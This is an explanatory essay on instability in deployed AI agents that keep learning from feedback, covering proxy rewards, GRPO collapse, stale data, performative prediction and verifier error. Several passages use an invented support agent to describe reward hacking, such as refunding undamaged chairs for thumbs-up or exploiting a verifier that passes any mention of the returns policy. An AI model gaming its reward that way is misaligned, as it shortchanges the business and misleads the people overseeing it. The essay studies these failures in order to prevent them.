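# Runaway learning in deployed AI agents and the checks on their feedback

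## What is a learning loop in a deployed agent, and what would it mean to bound it?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in several steps. It reads a request, calls tools such as a database search or a payment system, takes in the results and acts again. Developers train the model before release, and most then leave it unchanged, but some agents keep changing while people use them. A learning loop is the repeated cycle in which an agent's operators collect users' reactions, test results or automatic scores from live use, alter the agent in response, and then collect new feedback on what the altered agent does.

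The loop runs away when an error in one round affects the agent's behaviour, which supplies the evidence for the next round, so that the error grows instead of averaging out. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) review how teams operate reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*. They note that each update changes the experience collected in the next round, and that a run can continue without reliably producing improvement.

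### One cycle of an invented support agent

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an AI support agent to answer customers. A customer writes that a chair arrived with a cracked leg. The agent looks up the order and chooses to offer a refund rather than a replacement. The rule it uses to choose is its policy. In a language-model agent, the policy is a neural network together with its prompt and memory, and it gives each possible reply some probability.

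The customer clicks a thumbs-up and does not write again that week. Both are feedback signals, meaning observations that somebody can use to judge and change the agent. A script converts them into a number, perhaps one point for the thumbs-up and half a point for the silence. The resulting 1.5 is the proxy reward, the number the loop pushes up. The shop's true objective is roughly that customers get fair solutions at a cost the business can afford, and nobody measures that for each conversation. A replacement might have suited both sides better and still scored lower, because the customer would have had to wait for it.

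Overnight, a training program uses a few thousand scored conversations to adjust the agent so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The adjusted agent is called a candidate, to distinguish it from the deployed version that customers use. A gate is a rule that accepts, rejects or defers an update or a piece of feedback, and here it compares the two versions before release. If the candidate is released and does badly, the shop can restore the older version, which is called a rollback.

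If it does go live, the next day's customers get more refunds and fewer replacements, so the loop gathers less evidence than before about how replacements turn out. If this goes far enough, the agent refunds chairs that have nothing wrong with them and gets a thumbs-up each time. This is reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true objective.

The shop might add a verifier, which is a program, model or person that marks an output right or wrong. The verifier's false positive rate is the share of bad replies it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of good replies it rejects. Subtracting both from one gives Youden's index, J. A verifier that accepts 20% of bad replies and rejects 10% of good ones has a J of 0.7. At a J of zero, its verdicts carry no information. The pattern of its mistakes also matters. If the verifier is a script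 that passes every reply mentioning the returns policy, its error is systematic, and the agent may learn to exploit it by mentioning that policy.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into nearly the same stages: execution, feedback, candidate updates, selection and commitment. At the selection stage, its notation separates a proxy for how useful an update looks from the safety and authorisation evidence the update needs before the system commits it. For example, an instruction to offer the refund first may look very useful after a week of cracked chairs, but that does not authorise its use for sofas that cost two thousand pounds.

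### What can change, and how fast

*Meta-TTL (2026)* treats a language-model agent's policy as determined jointly by its weights (the numbers inside the network) and its prompt, so a designer can alter either. The agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and code, which a designer can change too.

Weights usually change slowly. Most providers of large language models train on fixed datasets and release new models every few months, according to *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026). But *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding company Cursor ships a retrained model as often as every five hours.

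An agent's memory can change between one customer and the next. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tests a system in which the weights stay fixed, but after each conversation the agent writes a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into a store it can search in later conversations.

The third kind of change is the most open-ended. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which *Agentic Visual Generation (2026)* cites as a precedent for recursive self-improvement, modifies its own code and keeps the variants that do well on benchmarks. The time those benchmarks take presumably sets its pace. A new tool can also give an agent powers that rewording could not, such as letting it issue refunds when before it could only recommend them.

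What an agent learns can be easy to reverse and still spread quickly. *Agentic Visual Generation* observes that weight updates can generalise beyond what an agent explicitly looks up, but are harder to inspect and roll back. An operator can read a line of memory and delete it, but that line can reach the next hundred customers before anyone has read it.

### How rewards move a policy, and how to measure the movement

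Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to update weights. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) traces it to the DeepSeekMath paper. The model makes a group of attempts at the same request, say eight, and a verifier scores each one. The training program calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average from its score, often also dividing by the spread of the scores. It then adjusts the weights so that the word choices in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less probable.

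These methods follow an estimated slope, the policy gradient. In their basic form, the estimate holds only for on-policy data, meaning data generated by the same version of the policy. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi point out that once the weights change, earlier conversations are stale. How much this matters is less settled than textbooks suggest. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that reward-guided training of language models has worked even when developers rarely refresh the policy that generates the data, and that theory has lagged behind this practice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tolerable delay depends on the update rule and on what the system records with each conversation.

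The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy P and an old policy Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. Let the furniture agent have only two outputs, refund and replacement. The old policy offers each half the time; the new one offers the refund 90% of the time. Then D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), which is about 0.37. A move from 50% to 60% gives only 0.02, so a shift four times as large counts for roughly eighteen times as much. Order matters too: measured from the old policy to the new one, the larger shift comes to 0.51. And the number is blind to quality. It would be exactly the same if refunds were the right answer nine times in ten.

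### Five failures under one name

Engineers say that training "diverged" when several quite different things have gone wrong, none of which is KL divergence in the sense just given.

In the most literal case, the parameters grow without limit. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on ground that never changed. With a standard algorithm, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. The weights grew steadily during training. A penalty on large weights reduced the decline but kept the weights so small that the robot could not commit to good behaviour. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a hard cap on the weights mitigated similar collapses in simulated robots.

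Language models may share this weakness. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of up to 314 million parameters on one language after another and found that they eventually became slower to learn a new one. This slowdown came later in larger models. Parameter growth was one of several factors correlated with it, but the experiment did not isolate a single cause. The models were also much smaller than those behind commercial agents, and they learned by predicting text, without rewards.

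A learning loop can instead oscillate, with the agent correcting, overshooting and correcting back. *Continual Learning Bench (2026)* describes an agent that forecast furniture sales. It concluded from a score of 0.945 that it had overpredicted demand for some products in New York, including a king-size bed frame. It flattened the bed-frame forecast, scored 0.936, and then decided that it had underpredicted demand for the bed frame. Each reaction was reasonable on its own, but the agent gave the latest score too much weight relative to its longer view of demand.

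Drift is gradual change over many updates, each of which need not look alarming. Chen and colleagues suggest that it could arise when a selection step leaves out relevant constraints or counterexamples, and so keeps admitting updates whose safety assumptions fail elsewhere. Such drift would be easy to miss in the furniture shop, where the refund rate could climb a point a week while the thumbs-up rate also climbed.

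On a plateau, learning stops. This can happen in GRPO when every attempt in a group earns the same score, because every advantage is then zero and, as Verma explains, the model learns nothing from that group. A plateau may mean that the agent has mastered the task or that it has stopped trying anything new.

Collapse is a fall of true performance to a very low level, often with all outputs becoming alike. Researchers define it by quantities they can log. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics (2026)* counts a collapse when reward drops below half its value within 50 training steps and stays there for at least 10. In its runs, entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, rose sharply at the onset. *Long-MDR (2026)* uses the word for nearly the opposite pattern, a sustained fall in entropy together with a plateau in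 reward. Its remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue training with more pressure to explore. An alarm set for one of these patterns would miss the other. Both definitions also depend on the reward, so neither would catch the agent that earns a steady 1.5 points by refunding undamaged chairs.

Collapse can also happen without a change in the environment. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress (2026)* describes models that train on their own code solutions and first improve, then get worse at the same task. It attributes the decline to continued optimisation narrowing the policy around brittle patterns that happen to correlate with reward.

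### Ways to bound a loop

Bounding a learning loop means deciding in advance how much it may change the agent and on what grounds. Designers have at least five limits to set.

- The size of each update. The shop can cap the KL divergence between candidate and deployed version, or clip how much any one word's probability may count in a single update. *CPGD (2025)* reports that clipping without a KL term can let large policy shifts through and end in collapse.
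- The total change from some fixed reference version. If the refund rate goes from 50% to 90% in four steps of ten points, each step has a KL divergence below 0.04, and a cap at that level passes all four. The distance from the starting point is still 0.37.
- The evidence an update needs. This might be a minimum number of conversations, a test suite that the candidate must pass, or a live comparison with the deployed version.
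- The scope of what may change. Tablan and colleagues let their agent record only what to avoid after a failure whose right answer it never received. Zhang and colleagues want explicit limits on what a self-improving system may modify, with independent validation of any change to its own evaluators.
- Who approves. It can be a person, a fixed program or the learner itself.

All five limit change, but none makes the feedback correct. A tight cap keeps a good agent good for a while, but it also stops a mediocre agent from improving much. The strictest limit is to allow no change at all, and most of the industry has chosen something close to that.

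### Why let a deployed agent learn?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi argue most directly against freezing. They criticize what they call "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it at release and retrain when performance has sunk too low. They define "measurable deployment" as a setting where the agent has too little capacity, time or data to find the best possible policy but still receives a usable reward after release. They argue that the best agent in such a setting never stops learning.

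Their reason is that the world changes in four ways. The agent's own actions change its surroundings, for example when recommendations alter people's tastes. Outside factors such as seasons or new regulations change conditions. The people in charge change their goals. Situations also arise that no finite training phase contained. Their argument exempts problems that remain within the agent's abilities, such as checkers, which a program has provably solved.

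Behdin and colleagues use the ride-hailing company Lyft as one of their main examples. In 2021 Lyft deployed a system for matching drivers to riders that updated its estimates from live outcomes. Offline training is a poor substitute because each match moves a driver and changes the next set of choices. According to the company, the system produced millions of additional rides a year and more than $30 million in extra annual revenue. Before a global rollout, Lyft alternated between policies in live service to measure the effect of each. Its engineers conceded that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

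Agents can also learn through memory, which takes fewer resources. On a simulated banking help desk, Tablan and colleagues raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times its baseline by telling the model only whether each finished conversation had succeeded. When they also supplied the correct steps after failures, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline. With the same kind of corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. These gains probably overstate the method's benefits, because the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, the agent met each task four times, and the feedback was never wrong.

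In ordinary practice, however, teams often leave the model's weights alone. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied 20 deployed or pilot agents in depth and found that 14 used off-the-shelf models whose weights the team had not tuned. Only one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Teams told them that tuning takes a lot of work and may have to be redone when the underlying model is updated. In the accompanying survey, 74% of respondents relied on people to check outputs. The data end in November 2025, come largely through the researchers' own networks, and describe how teams build agents, so they are only indirect evidence on whether agents learn after release. Still, a team that avoids tuning weights before launch is unlikely to do it nightly afterwards. Tablan and colleagues note that doing so also requires training infrastructure and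 a new safety evaluation for every update, and risks making the model forget old skills.

The safety argument for freezing an agent's policy is that a team can test it thoroughly and catalogue its failures before anyone depends on it. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed policy in a changing world either degrades or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. This is true, but it doesn't show that updating the policy is less risky.

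The two camps disagree less about retraining than they seem to. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning, and object mainly that people outside the agent decide when it happens. A support agent that its owners retrain every quarter on last quarter's conversations is therefore also in a learning loop, though a slow one that staff control. Its errors can still compound, but staff have three months between updates to notice them.

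The harder disagreement is over the reward. Behdin and colleagues restrict their claim to cases where the signal "exists and can be trusted". Their examples of reliable feedback that companies fail to use are click-through rates, revenue and suggestion acceptance rates. A company can count all three accurately, but each is a proxy reward, as is the thumbs-up from the customer with the cracked chair.

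## Why can a loop become unstable even when its feedback is accurate?

Even if the furniture shop had solved its reward problem and every signal it collected were correct, the loop could still become unstable, because the agent's behaviour changes what the agent is learning about.

Let the agent attach a goodwill credit to each apology, and let the shop aim to pay what customers consider fair. Every week it surveys them, they answer truthfully, and it sets next week's credit to the average answer. But people's idea of fair depends partly on what the shop paid last time. If x is this week's credit in pounds, then

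x(next) = c + g·x

Here c is what customers would expect from a shop that had paid nothing. The gain, g, is how much an extra pound this week adds to next week's answer. Suppose c = 1 and the credit starts at zero. With g = 0.5, the credit goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and settles at 2. With g = 1.1, it goes to 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64 and keeps growing, passing £50 in week 19, even though the survey is right every week.

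An obvious precaution is to move only part of the way towards each new answer. With a step size η between 0 and 1, the rule becomes

x(next) = x + η·(c + g·x − x)

and each week multiplies the distance from the balance point, c/(1 − g), by 1 − η(1 − g). This cures overshoot. Suppose a generous week left customers so content that they asked for much less the next, with g = −1.5 and c = 10. The balance point is £4, but from a start of £3 full steps give 5.5, 1.75, 7.38 and ever wider swings. A step size of 0.2 gives 3.5, 3.75, 3.88 and settles.

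Small steps help much less when the gain is above 1. At g = 1.1 the multiplier is 1 + 0.1η, which exceeds 1 for every positive step size. With a step size of 0.1, the distance doubles in about 70 weeks instead of about 7. This leaves more time to respond, but it also makes the early sign, the ratio of each change to the one before, harder to detect. The ratio falls from 1.1 at full steps to 1.01 at a tenth of the step, where ordinary weekly noise would hide it.

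The direct remedy is to lower the gain. If the shop paid only 80% of the survey answer, the gain would fall from 1.1 to 0.88 and the credit would settle at £6.67. The credit would then be stable, but it would stay below the £8.33 that customers would by then expect.

### The contraction condition

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this kind of loop settles. They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. A bank that predicts a high risk of default, for example, charges a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier. They studied repeated retraining, in which each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous model brought about. Their guarantee rests on three assumptions:

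- The data are ε-sensitive. Moving the model's parameters by some distance shifts the distribution of the data by at most ε times that distance. The measure of the shift is the earth mover's distance, roughly how far one would have to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, is β-smooth. Its slope changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data do.
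- The loss is γ-strongly convex. It curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, so it has a single well-defined lowest point.

Under these assumptions, one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, that factor is below 1, so retraining is a contraction and repeated rounds converge to one stable model from any starting point.

The condition is tight. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can diverge when the condition fails, using squared error and an outcome equal to 1 + εθ, where θ is the model's parameter. This example has the same form as the goodwill credit, with ε in place of g. For squared error β equals γ, so the threshold for ε is 1. The convexity assumption matters just as much. In their example with a linear loss, the parameter flips between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond to the model.

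They also analysed small gradient steps in place of full retraining. The guarantee for small steps requires an even stricter limit on ε, which is below one half when β = γ, however small the step. This condition is sufficient but looks conservative, since the goodwill credit settles under small steps for any positive gain below 1.

Retraining can also settle on a model that does not have the lowest loss. In one of their examples, a model predicts a coin flip whose odds shift with the forecast. If the true effect and the feedback strength are both 0.2, retraining settles on a weight of 0.25, but a weight of 0.33 would give the lowest loss.

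The theorem does not cover a language-model agent, because the losses of large neural networks are not convex in their weights. Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) changes the condition on how the data respond and proves convergence for some non-convex losses. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops all conditions on how the data respond. Its result applies to "no-regret" learners, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If losses are bounded and the operator deploys a random mixture of all the models such a learner has produced, the mixture is approximately stable.

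In one simple example, the outcome is 1 when the model predicts one half or less, and 0 otherwise. If the model is retrained on only the latest data, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on the whole history instead moves them toward one half, which happens to be the best answer. Keeping old data in the training set can therefore be an easy way to prevent oscillation.

It is a weaker remedy for growth. The guarantee covers the mixture but not the newest model, which is the one most companies would deploy. If the shop capped its credit at £50, paying everyone £50 would count as stable, because customers would expect £56 and £50 is the closest amount allowed.

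### Estimates that learn from estimates

An agent's own forecasts can also make its learning diverge. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each situation, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) examines a combination of three ingredients that the textbook writers Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the deadly triad. The first is function approximation, where a single set of weights produces the values of all situations. The second is bootstrapping, where the program corrects one estimate towards a later estimate of its own instead of waiting for the final result. The third is off-policy data, which come from behaviour other than that of the policy under study.

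Two situations are enough to show the danger. The network has one weight, w. It values the first situation at w and the second, which always follows, at 2w. No reward ever arrives, so the correct weight is zero. Later rewards count a little less than immediate ones, by a discount factor that this field also writes as γ. Bootstrapping moves the first value towards γ·2w, and with a learning rate of α the update is

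w(next) = w + α(γ·2w − w) = w·[1 + α(2γ − 1)]

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies the weight by 1.08. After 100 updates, the weight has grown about 2,200-fold, even though every reward the program received was correctly zero. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 delays this growth to about 970 updates but does not prevent it.

The instability comes from updating only the first situation. Suppose the task ends after the second situation and the program updates that one too. The second update multiplies the weight by 0.6, so the two updates together shrink it to about 65% of its former size. Data from the agent's own complete runs would include both situations.

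In practice, value estimates explode less often than the algebra suggests. Van Hasselt and colleagues tried 336 settings on each of 57 Atari games, and no estimate grew without bound, though many became impossibly large. With rewards capped at 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, yet 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning, a standard bootstrapping method, produced estimates above that limit. Estimates often rose above a million and then usually came back down.

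A value estimate above that ceiling is an early sign of trouble. In the furniture shop, where a conversation earns at most 1.5 points, an estimate of 4 already proves there is a problem. The standard remedy is to bootstrap from a separate copy of the network that changes only occasionally. In the Atari tests, this made absurd values much less common, as did waiting for more real rewards before bootstrapping. In the two-situation example, the separate copy slows the divergence but doesn't stop it.

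### Stale data

GRPO scores whole attempts and does not bootstrap, so it avoids this problem. It still does worse when its data come from an older policy, as they often do. Generating long attempts takes time, and large training systems save time by updating the model while older versions are still producing text. The shop's overnight training also comes to rely on data from an older policy. Its first update uses conversations held by the current version, but by the hundredth update the candidate has moved a hundred steps away from the agent the customers talked to.

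*GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of data lag on training with mathematics problems, where a checker can compare each answer with a known one. The runs differed only in how many updates the data lagged behind. With no lag, training was stable. With a lag of 8 updates it collapsed around step 220, with 16 around step 150, and with 32 around step 130. None of the collapsed runs recovered.

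One explanation is that stale data make successive updates point the same way, so the program keeps correcting for a mistake it has already corrected, and overshoots. In normal training, the direction of each update is nearly unrelated to that of the previous one, so errors partly cancel.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how lag and learning rate combine to cause collapse. They refreshed the data-generating copy of the model every S updates and varied both S and the learning rate. For two small Llama models, every run in the main grid was stable when S times the learning rate was at most 1.6 millionths, and every run collapsed when it was at least 3.2 millionths. With S = 32, training at a learning rate of 1 in 10 million collapsed after 320 updates. In a longer test with the rate a fifth lower, training stayed stable for about 1,400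 updates.

Inside the unstable region, though, a lower learning rate only delayed the collapse. Cutting the rate tenfold moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320, and some of the runs that collapsed had improved at first. A small enough step can cure this failure, though not the runaway goodwill credit, because the error from stale data is roughly proportional to lag times step. The experiments used mathematics tasks, mostly with one run per setting, and none of the usual corrections for stale data. A larger Qwen model showed the same timing pattern but took twice as long to collapse, so the numbers need to be measured again for each model.

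A jump in the similarity between successive updates may not give early warning of every collapse. Xu and colleagues found that this similarity jumped at about step 180 in a run that collapsed at step 220, and at about step 80 in a run that collapsed at step 150. But Song and colleagues found that near the stability boundary, a run that will fail can look healthy until shortly before it does. The product of lag and learning rate is a better guide because an operator knows it before training starts.

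The most direct remedy is to refresh the data more often or lower the learning rate in proportion to the lag. Other methods work despite the lag. Xu and colleagues shrink the part of each update that repeats the last one, and skip the update if the overlap is too large. *Stale but Stable* (2026) tightens the limit on how much a word's probability can change, but only for the stalest words.

*COPC* (2026) studies agents that have a critic, a second network that estimates values, and so have all three ingredients of the deadly triad. In its search task, most of the competing methods for handling stale data collapsed late in training. Correcting both the policy's probabilities and the critic's estimates kept training stable, and the gains persisted at a lag of 64 updates. Training with these corrections also ran 1.7 times as fast as fully synchronised training, which gives some idea of how much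 requiring fresh data would slow it down.

### Two programs that disagree about one model

Data can be off-policy even with no delay. Most teams generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Even with the same weights, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same word because they round and add numbers in different orders. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) links this mismatch to training runs of tool-using agents that failed suddenly after a period of steady learning.

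*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the cleanest test because it compares training runs that differ only in their text generator. One used ordinary software, and the other used a generator built to match the training program bit for bit. With the ordinary software, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching generator, both kept rising, to 0.753 and 0.534.

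The two programs' probabilities differed very little on average, but for a few words one program's probability was nearly three times the other's. In the first ten steps of a smaller run, the mismatch caused 17.3% of the checked word probabilities to fall when the reward should have raised them, or to rise when it should have lowered them. None of them moved in the wrong direction when the software was matched.

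KL divergence can miss this failure. In one GRPO run, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps while the usual KL estimates stayed almost flat. A more direct sign is the gap between the two programs' probabilities for the same words, and the largest gaps matter more than the average. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) separates the mismatch into a part due to delay and a part due to software, so a team can log each and fix the one causing the problem. Matching the software exactly removes the second part but runs somewhat slower. A suitable combination of existing statistical corrections came close to the exact version's results.

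### Shrinking variety

Correct rewards can also narrow what an agent tries. Suppose offering a replacement part is the best reply for some damaged chairs, and the verifier always recognises this. If the agent offers a part 5% of the time, about a third of its groups of eight attempts will include an offer. At 1%, only 8% will. Each time the usual reply succeeds, the offer becomes rarer, and if the agent stops making it, the verifier has no chance to reward it.

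Zhang and colleagues list such "entropy collapse" among the standard hazards of this training, and note that the developers of the well-known system DAPO saw it in their first GRPO experiments. The signs are falling entropy and a growing share of groups in which every attempt earns the same score. The remedy is to reserve some attempts for less likely replies, which in live use means giving some customers an answer that the agent currently rates as worse.

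### Rare situations after tool calls

Agents that use tools seem especially fragile. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), developers of several search and tool-use systems saw GRPO collapse, while PPO, an older method with a critic, stayed comparatively stable. Researchers disagree about why. That paper attributes the collapse to a spiral that starts early in training, in which the probabilities of both right and wrong answers fall. A team could watch for this by tracking the probability the model gives to known correct answers.

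*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* reports sudden jumps in the probability of control tokens, the markers that structure a tool call. The model could still use the tools but no longer produced the right format. Alternating reward training with training on worked examples made runs much more stable, but the resulting models did worse on unfamiliar formats and content.

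*Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (Aditya Challapally, Microsoft, 2026) gives a different explanation, based on long training runs for tool-using agents. A tool can put an agent in situations that its own words would never have produced. The shop's order database, for example, might return a half-empty record or forty lines of courier codes. The training program compares the agent with a fixed earlier version, called the reference policy, which gives very low probability to many of the actions the agent now takes in those situations. The program weights each sample by the ratio of the new probability to the old, and that ratio becomes volatile when the old probability is very small.

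If a reply's probability rises from 50% to 55%, its weight is the ratio of the two, 1.1, but if it rises from 1% to 6%, its weight is 6. The noise in an update grows with the square of the weight, so the same five-point rise contributes 36 rather than 1.21 whenever that reply comes up. As training goes on, more of the data come from situations after a tool call, and a few samples begin to dominate the updates.

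This problem can go unnoticed in averages for a long time. Microsoft reports that loss, reward, entropy and overall KL divergence all stayed steady while the extreme weights grew. As an early sign, it recommends the 95th percentile of the size of the log-ratio, calculated separately for text-only situations and for those that follow a tool call. A supporting sign is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. If one of 100 samples has 50 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size is under nine.

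The most direct remedy is to restrict what tools can return, such as to a short record with fixed fields. In Microsoft's tests, this suppressed the growth of extreme weights. The post also recommends KL limits and rollback, and says that changes to the optimiser may delay this failure without reliably preventing it.

The evidence is weaker than for the software mismatch. The experiments were small and short by design, the post does not name the model, and it promotes a monitoring toolkit that Microsoft built. But growth after tool calls is easy to log, so checking for it takes a team little effort even if it finds none.

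### Networks that stop learning

Loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn anything new, is the oldest worry about endless training. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues used a simulated walker to show that it can happen even when the rewards are accurate and the world doesn't change. They countered it by continually resetting a small share of the network's least-used units to random values. Later work introduced a hard cap on weights and looked for the same problem in language models, but it hasn't settled what years of nightly reward training would do to a commercial agent.

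Steadily growing weights are one warning that an agent is losing its ability to learn. A more direct test is to train a copy of each month's agent on the same small, unfamiliar task and count the updates it needs. If the count keeps rising, the shop can retrain from the original weights on its stored conversations. This restores the ability to learn, but the shop has to pay for all the training again.

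## When does wrong feedback merely slow learning, and when does it reverse it?

A learning loop can become unstable even with perfect rewards. Real verifiers also make mistakes, and each mistake pushes the policy the wrong way. If the mistakes are random, the correct verdicts usually outweigh them and learning only slows. But if the agent can learn to cause a mistake, a verifier that looked accurate at the start can end up training the agent to fail.

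### When mistakes fall at random

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how random verifier mistakes affect GRPO. Their simplest case has a single request, and each possible reply is either good or bad. The share of the agent's replies that are bad is p. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to a reply it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. If FP is its false positive rate and FN is its false negative rate, then J = 1 − FN − FP.

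A good reply earns 1 − FN on average, and a bad one earns FP. The average reward over all replies is therefore

q = (1 − p)(1 − FN) + p·FP = (1 − FN) − J·p

Because each reward is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)).

After GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the standard deviation, the expected advantage is J·p/σ(p) for a good reply and −J(1 − p)/σ(p) for a bad one. The difference is J/σ(p).

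It remains to turn that gap into a change in behaviour. In the simplified agent, p depends on an internal score z through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and training adjusts the score. With a learning rate of η, the average update changes z by −η·p(1 − p)·J/σ(p). A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where t counts updates. Every factor after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, bad replies die out. If J is below zero, they take over. The factor p²(1 − p)² makes learning slow when the agent is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because few groups of attempts then contain both kinds of reply to compare.

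Suppose half the furniture agent's replies to a certain complaint are bad. At p = 0.5 the last factor is 1/16, and three verifiers give these results:

| Verifier | FN | FP | J | σ(p) | dp/dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.125η |
| Mediocre | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.497 | −0.063η |
| Misleading | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.497 | +0.038η |

The agent still learns at half speed from the mediocre verifier, even though a quarter of that verifier's verdicts are wrong. Every update based on the misleading verifier's feedback makes the agent worse, so collecting more of that feedback speeds up the damage.

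Learning with the mediocre verifier runs at half speed at the midpoint, and it slows further relative to the perfect verifier as bad replies become rarer. According to the equation, training that starts from p = 0.5 needs about 2.3 times as many updates with the mediocre verifier as with the perfect one to bring bad replies down to 10%, and about 4.6 times as many to bring them down to 1%. With a perfect verifier, the standard deviation shrinks as the replies become uniformly good, and dividing by it magnifies the few differences that remain. A verifier that keeps rejecting good replies keeps the standard deviation large. Rad and colleagues show that the share of bad replies eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are any.

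### The test on programming problems

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They used unit tests to check whether each program was correct, then corrupted the results at random, at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

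| J | FP | FN | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction where the equation predicts. The fall at J = −0.1 is surprisingly steep for such a weak misleading signal. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero. This would have added false negatives to the ones they had injected, and may explain part of the fall.

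At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their long-run rates, but those favour the verifier with only false positives. The early rates explain the result better. When 87% of programs are bad, as they were at the start, the equation gives an advantage gap of about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The gap is larger with only false negatives because rewards are rarer, so each one stands out more.

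The paper's summary of its theory is "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J is positive, noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends. The experiment doesn't establish this, since the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. The theory also assumes that nothing holds the agent near its starting point. Many teams add a penalty on KL divergence from a reference version, and then the endpoint does depend on J. Suppose the reference version is wrong half the time and the learning rate is ten times the strength of the penalty. By the paper's equation, the agent then settles at about 7% bad replies with the perfect verifier in the first table and about 17% with the mediocre one, however long training lasts. The penalty helps when the verifier is misleading, since the agent settles at about 76% bad replies instead of 100%.

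### Mistakes that arrive together

The derivation also assumes that verdicts are independent, but errors can share a cause. For example, if the answer key for a question is wrong, the verifier will reject every right answer to it. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) estimates an error correlation of 0.53 across eight attempts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier error. Gupta and Joshi note that shared difficulty may explain part of this correlation. By the usual formula for correlated samples, eight such verdicts average out errors only about as well as 1.7 independent ones.

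Correlated mistakes need not change the average direction of learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) consider a verifier that, with probability f, reverses all its verdicts in a group of attempts together. The reversal negates every advantage, so on average the agent receives (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f of the correct signal. This fraction is again J, since both error rates equal f.

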